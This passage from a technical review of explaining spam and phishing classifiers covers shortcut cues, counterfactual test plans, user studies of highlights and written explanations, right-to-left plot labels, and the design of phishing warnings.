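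Errors on the inference task were harder to repair. HANS, a test built to expose reliance on shared words, includes pairs in which the second sentence repeats words from the first but doesn't follow from it. BERT's overall accuracy on HANS was 52.4 per cent. Fine-tuning on balanced groups raised it to 56.8, and retraining only the last layer didn't help. The largest gain, 12.6 points, came from a method that trains a small model on the cues alone, combines its predictions with BERT's during training, and gives more weight to examples that go against the cues. This method's results had a standard deviation of 4.4 points across three runs.

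### When the cue survives the repair

An attribution penalty can succeed by its own measure and still leave the errors in place. Suppose "unsubscribe" and "preferences" always occur together in newsletter footers, and a linear filter gives 3 points to the first and none to the second. A penalty on "unsubscribe" can simply move the points:

| | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
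| Attribution of "unsubscribe" | 3 | 0 |
| Attribution of "preferences" | 0 | 3 |
| Fall in score from rewording "unsubscribe" | 3 | 0 |
| Fall in score from rewording both | 3 | 3 |

Every newsletter keeps its old score, so the filter makes the same false positives. Repeating the edit for "unsubscribe" alone would miss this too.

Wang and colleagues trained BERT to tell surgeons from other physicians in short biographies, using data in which most of the surgeons were men and most of the others were women. Accuracy was 5.5 points higher for women than for men. Masking the gendered words they had identified, in both training and test biographies, reduced the gap only to 4.6 points and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. The gap may have remained because other words carried the same information, but their method had also missed some of the gendered words. Masking the identified words only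 during training reduced the gap to 0.9 points, but mainly because accuracy for women dropped from 99.5 to 92.4 per cent.

Kennedy and colleagues' results are more encouraging. After the penalty, "mosques" and "muhammad" also became less important, though neither was on the list of penalized words, so BERT didn't simply shift its reliance to those two words. But this evidence comes from the same attribution method that the penalty used, a weakness that Harkare and colleagues' heat-maps share. A network can satisfy a gradient penalty by making its score flat close to each training text, while the score still changes just as much when the word is deleted.

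Several measurements would reveal a surviving cue:

- Repeat the counterfactual edits on the repaired classifier, including edits that reword the cue and its usual companions together.
- Compute attributions with a method that the penalty did not use.
- Train a small classifier to predict, from the rest of each message, whether the cue was there. If it succeeds, its strongest words are the companions to include in the joint edits.
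- Count false positives among new messages that contain the companions but not the cue.

Ravuru and Srivastava made the first of these measurements with held-out edits. Retraining BERT's last layer reduced the average effect of the confirmed cues by 62 per cent.

### A test plan for "invoice"

A suspected cue in a working filter has no answer key, unlike a planted shortcut, so the owner should fix the measure and the sample size before looking at any results. The number of messages depends on the smallest effect worth repairing and on how much the effect varies between messages:

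number of messages ≈ 7.85 × (standard deviation / smallest effect)²

Suppose the owner cares about effects of at least 0.5 points on the log-odds score, which would move a message's predicted probability from 50 to 62 per cent. If a trial with 20 messages gives a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the test needs 71 messages for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Preparing 90 leaves room for failed edits.

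1. Collect legitimate messages that contain "invoice", about half of them wrongly flagged and half correctly passed. Take no more than one from each sender, because fifty copies of one company's template provide little more evidence than one.
2. Write two edited versions of each. One changes "Your invoice for March is attached" to "Your bill for March is attached". The other is a control that changes a different word and keeps the cue, such as "Your invoice for March is enclosed".
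3. Ask someone who doesn't know the purpose of the test to label all the versions in random order. Discard any message whose label changes.
4. Subtract the score of the version without "invoice" from the score of the control. The average difference is the effect of the word.

The control matters because the owner selected half of the messages for their high scores, and almost any change might lower those.

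Suppose 80 messages survive the checks and the average effect is 0.9 points. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.2, so the word clearly has an effect. The owner should also count how many decisions change. If 22 of the 40 flagged messages pass without "invoice", but only 3 pass with the control edit, the word accounts for roughly half of these false positives, and the rest need a different explanation.

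Making the same edits to real spam shows how many scams a repair might let through. If 20 of 95 scams would get through with "bill" in place of "invoice", the filter needs better evidence against them, and a scammer could already evade it by swapping the word.

After retraining on balanced groups, the owner repeats the test with new messages that played no part in the repair. The results might look like this:

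| Measurement | Old filter | Repaired filter |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of "invoice" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Effect of rewording "invoice", "payment" and "due" together | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| False positives among 8,000 legitimate messages | 100 | 88 |
| Missed messages among 2,000 spam | 100 | 118 |

The second row shows that the filter now relies on the companion words, which would explain why false positives fell so little. Judged by the first row alone, the repair would seem to have worked. The next attempt should balance the groups on all three words.

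The rise in missed spam also needs a statistical test. If the repaired filter misses 30 messages that the old one caught and catches 12 that the old one missed, the loss is probably real, because chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven only about 1 per cent of the time. Retraining can shift all the scores, so the owner should set the threshold again on separate mail before comparing the filters. It's also worth testing both filters on mail from another source and repeating the training a few times.

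An owner testing ten suspected cues needs a stricter significance level. If ten harmless words are tested independently at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false confirmation is 40 per cent. Testing each word at the 0.5 per cent level lowers that chance to about 5 per cent, but raises the number of messages needed per cue from 71 to about 120.

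## Showing explanations to analysts and users

An attribution can describe a filter accurately and still not help the person reading it. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* therefore adds utility to the criteria of faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation has utility if it helps someone achieve a goal. Measuring this requires experiments that record what people do with an explanation as well as what they think of it.

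### Predicting the classifier and deciding about a message

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes an experiment with classifiers that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Participants guessed a classifier's verdict on a review, then edited the review to make the classifier less confident. They saw explanations during training but not during the test, so the explanations could help only if participants learned something from them that applied to new reviews. None of the explanation methods clearly helped participants guess the verdicts of either a linear word-count model or BERT.

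The editing task had better results. People who had seen the linear model's weights during their training lowered its confidence more in the test. The researchers also trained a linear model to imitate BERT. Showing participants the imitation's weights and a list of its strongest cue words significantly helped them manipulate BERT. Such a list could help analysts understand a filter, but it would also help spammers evade it.

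An analyst usually has the highlights on screen when deciding, so people's failure to predict a classifier without them doesn't fully show how useful they are. But Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, found that attributions were only marginally useful to a person making decisions and sometimes led to worse decisions.

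Explanations can lead users to rely too much on a filter. If the filter is right about 90 of 100 messages, a user who accepts every verdict makes 90 correct decisions, which may be more than the user would make alone, but catches none of the ten errors. A persuasive explanation can therefore raise average accuracy while making users worse at noticing mistakes, so experiments need to report results separately for correct and incorrect verdicts.

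In *Can Large Language Models Automate Phishing Warning Explanations?*, Cau, Desolda and colleagues (2025) compared phishing warnings in an experiment with 750 people, each of whom saw one type of explanation. Some explanations named a suspicious feature, such as a link whose text doesn't match its destination. Counterfactual explanations described a change that would have made the email look safe, such as a matching link. Explanations that named a feature worked better against real phishing, while counterfactual ones reduced false alarms.

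Experts wrote some of the explanations that named a feature, and the language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 wrote the rest. The models' explanations protected people about as well as the experts' did. Claude's showed a trend towards fewer clicks on dangerous links. Participants found Llama's explanations clearer, but these did not bring the same benefit.

### Why people prefer written reasons

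Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, asked 166 people to compare two explanations of verdicts on possibly fake product reviews. One highlighted words using relevance propagation, and the other listed reasons written by a language model. On a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (written reasons much better), the average ratings were 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.22 for trust and 0.83 for mental effort. Participants often found the highlights arbitrary. A few liked their speed, however, and several wanted short reasons combined with selected highlights.

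Five of the study's six scales, all except mental effort, were hardly distinct from one another, so the results on these five mostly reflect one general preference. For example, satisfaction and understandability had a correlation of about 0.99.

The written reasons also didn't come from the classifier's attributions. The language model read each review, reached its own verdict, and justified it with cues that ten interviewees had said they looked for, such as too much detail or a promotional tone. A second prompt asked for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation". One interviewee had found that fake reviews aren't always long and polished, so explanations based on the interviewees' cues could reinforce mistakes. Naveed and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure faithfulness or behaviour.

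### How colour and neighbouring words affect the reader

Readers can misjudge a highlight even when the number behind it is correct. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 people 150 short review sentences with randomly coloured words. For one word in each sentence, participants rated how important it had been to the model. Colour had by far the strongest effect, but it was not the only one:

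- Ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters, probably because longer words have a larger coloured area.
- Words with strong positive or negative sentiment got higher ratings, which suggests that people mixed their own judgement with the model's.
- The same colour got a lower rating in a longer sentence.
- Ratings rose over the course of the session.

The sentiment effect is a particular problem when analysts are looking for shortcuts. If it carries over to spam, an analyst may overrate the importance of a highlighted "prize" and underrate that of an equally highlighted word in a harmless footer.

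Word length also affected ratings in a German study and in another that used real integrated gradients scores. Showing the scores as bars instead of coloured backgrounds removed this effect. Some participants treated very pale colours as no colour, so small attributions may need printed numbers.

The colours of neighbouring words also affect how important a word seems. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, repeated the task with Wikipedia sentences. With random colours, a moderately coloured word such as "York" seemed more important if "New" before it had a stronger colour, but less important if a strongly coloured neighbour was outside the phrase. With SHAP values, the neighbour on the right within a phrase could make a word seem either more or less important. Since the direction of the effect changed between experiments,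 a simple colour correction is unlikely to work. For a common phrase such as "gift card", it may be better to delete the whole phrase and show one score for it.

The colour scale needs to stay the same across messages. LIME ranked "your" first in both Sajad's phishing email and its misspelled copy, although the score was nearly eight times as high in the copy. If each message had its own scale, "your" would have the darkest colour in both, whereas a shared scale would make it much paler in the original.

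Word fragments confuse readers in a different way. Sajad's SHAP results include "es", "cala", "acc" and "con" as separate entries. Sajad attributes such fragments to the tokenizer splitting misspelled words, but "es" appears even for the original email, where it probably comes from "escalation". Adding the signed scores of a word's fragments before display would give the reader one number for a recognisable word.

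### Right-to-left scripts

In Arabic, Hebrew, Persian and Urdu, the labels on SHAP and LIME plots can be unreadable even when the attributions are correct. Both tools pass their labels to a plotting library, usually Matplotlib, which in versions up to 3.10.8 draws the letters in the wrong order and doesn't join those of Arabic-based scripts.

Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, measured the damage using 200 words per language from classifiers for hate speech and offensive language. They drew each word as a plot label, ran a text-recognition program on it, and calculated the character error rate, the number of character edits needed to recover the word divided by its length. A rate of 0 means a perfect match, and a rate near 1 means almost none of the word was recognized correctly. The workaround in the table is a common fix that reshapes and reorders the letters before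 plotting, and SHAP-RTL is Zia and Malik's own software.

| Language | Default, 3.10.8 | Workaround, 3.10.8 | Default, 3.11.0 | Workaround, 3.11.0 | SHAP-RTL, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.839 | 0.013 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.815 | 0.009 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.838 | 0.136 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.344 | 0.981 | 0.361 |

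The workaround fails for Urdu because it substitutes special characters missing from the font for Urdu's sloping Nastaliq style. Matplotlib 3.11.0, released in June 2026, puts the letters in the right order automatically. Code that still uses the workaround reorders them twice, which makes the labels unreadable without raising an error. A team that upgrades Matplotlib should remove the workaround and check a few labels by eye.

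The remaining errors for Urdu and Hebrew come mainly from the recognition program, which also made mistakes on larger, correctly drawn labels. Zia and Malik did not test human readers. Their software keeps the plots' left-to-right layout and draws labels as images, which screen readers can't read. It also needs whole words, because a fragment of an Arabic-script word has no valid form of its own.

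### Summaries written by language models

A language model can turn a list of attributions into a plain sentence, but it can also add claims that the attributions don't support. Sajad's system gives the verdict, the confidence and LIME's top ten words to a small language model, Flan-T5-Small. It prompts the model to write one or two sentences relating the words to common phishing tactics, such as urgency or impersonation.

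In one of Sajad's examples, a phishing email about a problem with a subscription renewal asks the reader to review an attached document. The classifier labelled it legitimate with a confidence of 0.71. According to the summary, the message "appears routine and contains no social-engineering cues or suspicious tokens". Two genuine emails, one about a meeting and one about feedback, got the same sentence.

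The summary is wrong about the email and doesn't match the attributions. LIME's list shows that "your" and "subscription" pushed the missed email towards phishing. A low score can show that a classifier found little evidence of phishing, but the message may still contain some. A more accurate summary would be: "The filter passed this message. 'Review' and 'details' lowered its phishing score, while 'your' and 'subscription' raised it. The filter did not check the attachment."

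Sajad argues that the explanations show why the classifier made its mistakes and prompt users to check doubtful cases. In this example, the explanation was the same as for the genuine emails, so only the lower confidence would give the user a reason to check.

Zia and Malik's software also uses a larger model to write summaries, and they say that one Urdu summary shows how the surrounding language makes a word offensive. But the classifiers in their evaluation are logistic regressions on single words and pairs of adjacent words, so they can't use wider context. The summary may be a sensible reading of the post, but it doesn't describe how such a classifier works. Zia and Malik leave testing whether the summaries are faithful to future work.

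### What the pilot ratings measure

In Sajad's pilot study, 30 volunteers recruited through social media entered emails of their choice and rated the resulting explanations from 1 to 5. The explanations averaged 4.34 for clarifying the result and 4.22 for being concise and essential. Neither average is possible with exactly 30 whole-number ratings, so some people may have rated more than one email.

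These ratings measure plausibility. The volunteers saw a verdict, a confidence score and a summary, but couldn't tell which words had changed the classifier's score. If the system had used another email's attributions but still produced a sensible sentence about urgency, people could have rated it just as highly. The pilot also had no comparison group and didn't test whether the explanations helped anyone recognise phishing. Such a test matters because people in Cau and colleagues' experiment found Llama's warnings clearer but weren't better protected by them.

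Replacing the human raters with a language model doesn't solve the problem. In *XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026), a language model rated explanations of classifiers for tabular data on eight qualities, including faithfulness. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with human ratings. But the language model saw only the explanation and some background, such as the prediction and a few input values. It couldn't query the classifier, so it was judging only whether the explanation seemed faithful.

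An analyst can test whether a summary is faithful by checking its claims one at a time. If the summary lists urgency as a reason for the phishing score, the analyst can change "within 30 minutes" to "when convenient" and see whether the score falls. The analyst can also give the language model a shuffled list of attributions. If readers rate the resulting summaries as highly as the real ones, their ratings don't measure faithfulness.

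### What a phishing warning should contain

In *Explaining Phishing Attacks* (2023), Greco, Desolda and Esposito designed a warning that appears when someone clicks a link in a suspected phishing email. It blocks the link until the person responds, and the most prominent button leads back to safety. Its message describes a suspicious feature, the hazard it suggests, and the possible consequences. For example, it might explain that part of a web address is in an unusual position, that the link could lead to a fake website, and that the site might steal personal information.

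Greco and colleagues started with more than 140 features from earlier phishing detectors. They removed those that took too long to compute or were too technical to explain, then combined similar ones until 18 remained. They trained the classifier only on these, so every feature it uses has an explanation ordinary users can understand. To stop people from ignoring a familiar warning, the system randomly picks one of the three most important features and one of two ways to describe it.

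This variety can make the explanation less faithful. If the top feature adds 3 points to the score and the third adds 0.1, one warning in three will give a reason that hardly affected the score. The system should choose only among features that added substantially to the phishing score, and vary the wording if only one qualifies.

A counterfactual warning needs a similar check. Before telling the user that the email would have seemed safe with a matching link, the system should make that change and run the classifier again, because otherwise the warning is only a guess about how the classifier would label the edited email.

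Users also need to know how far to trust a warning. The review *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes an experiment on phishing warnings based on reports from other users. Of the features tested, the warnings' accuracy rate had the most influence. Higher accuracy helped people detect more phishing, reduced false positives and made people more likely to follow the warnings. Filters therefore still need to be more accurate, even if the wording of their warnings improves.

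Even the class name may need explaining. In interviews for *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), some participants were unsure whether "deceptive" reviews came from people or computers. Similarly, a user may not know whether "spam" means fraud or unwanted advertising.

### What to add for an analyst

An analyst needs to reproduce the decision and judge whether the filter should change. The table shows how the toy filter's decision on the message with "free", "prize" and "meeting" could be explained differently to analysts and users, with a threshold of 50 per cent.

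| | Warning for the user | Report for the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | This message looks like unwanted advertising | Spam probability 0.88, threshold 0.50, version of the filter |
| Reason | It contains both "free" and "prize" | The two words add 6 points together, 4 of them only because both are present; "meeting" subtracts 2 |
| Check | The filter would have allowed the message if either word had been missing | Deleting either word lowers the probability to 0.05 |
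| Reliability | How often such warnings are correct | Error rate for messages with the same cue, and any counterfactual tests of it |
| Next step | Leave the message in spam, or report a mistake | Release the message, correct its label, or investigate the cue |

The analyst's copy should also include the attribution settings, the full list of signed scores and the original text, with any language-model summary labelled as such. If the filter let a harmful message through and all the attributions are close to zero, the report should state that the filter did not recognise any cues, instead of highlighting the largest of the negligible scores.
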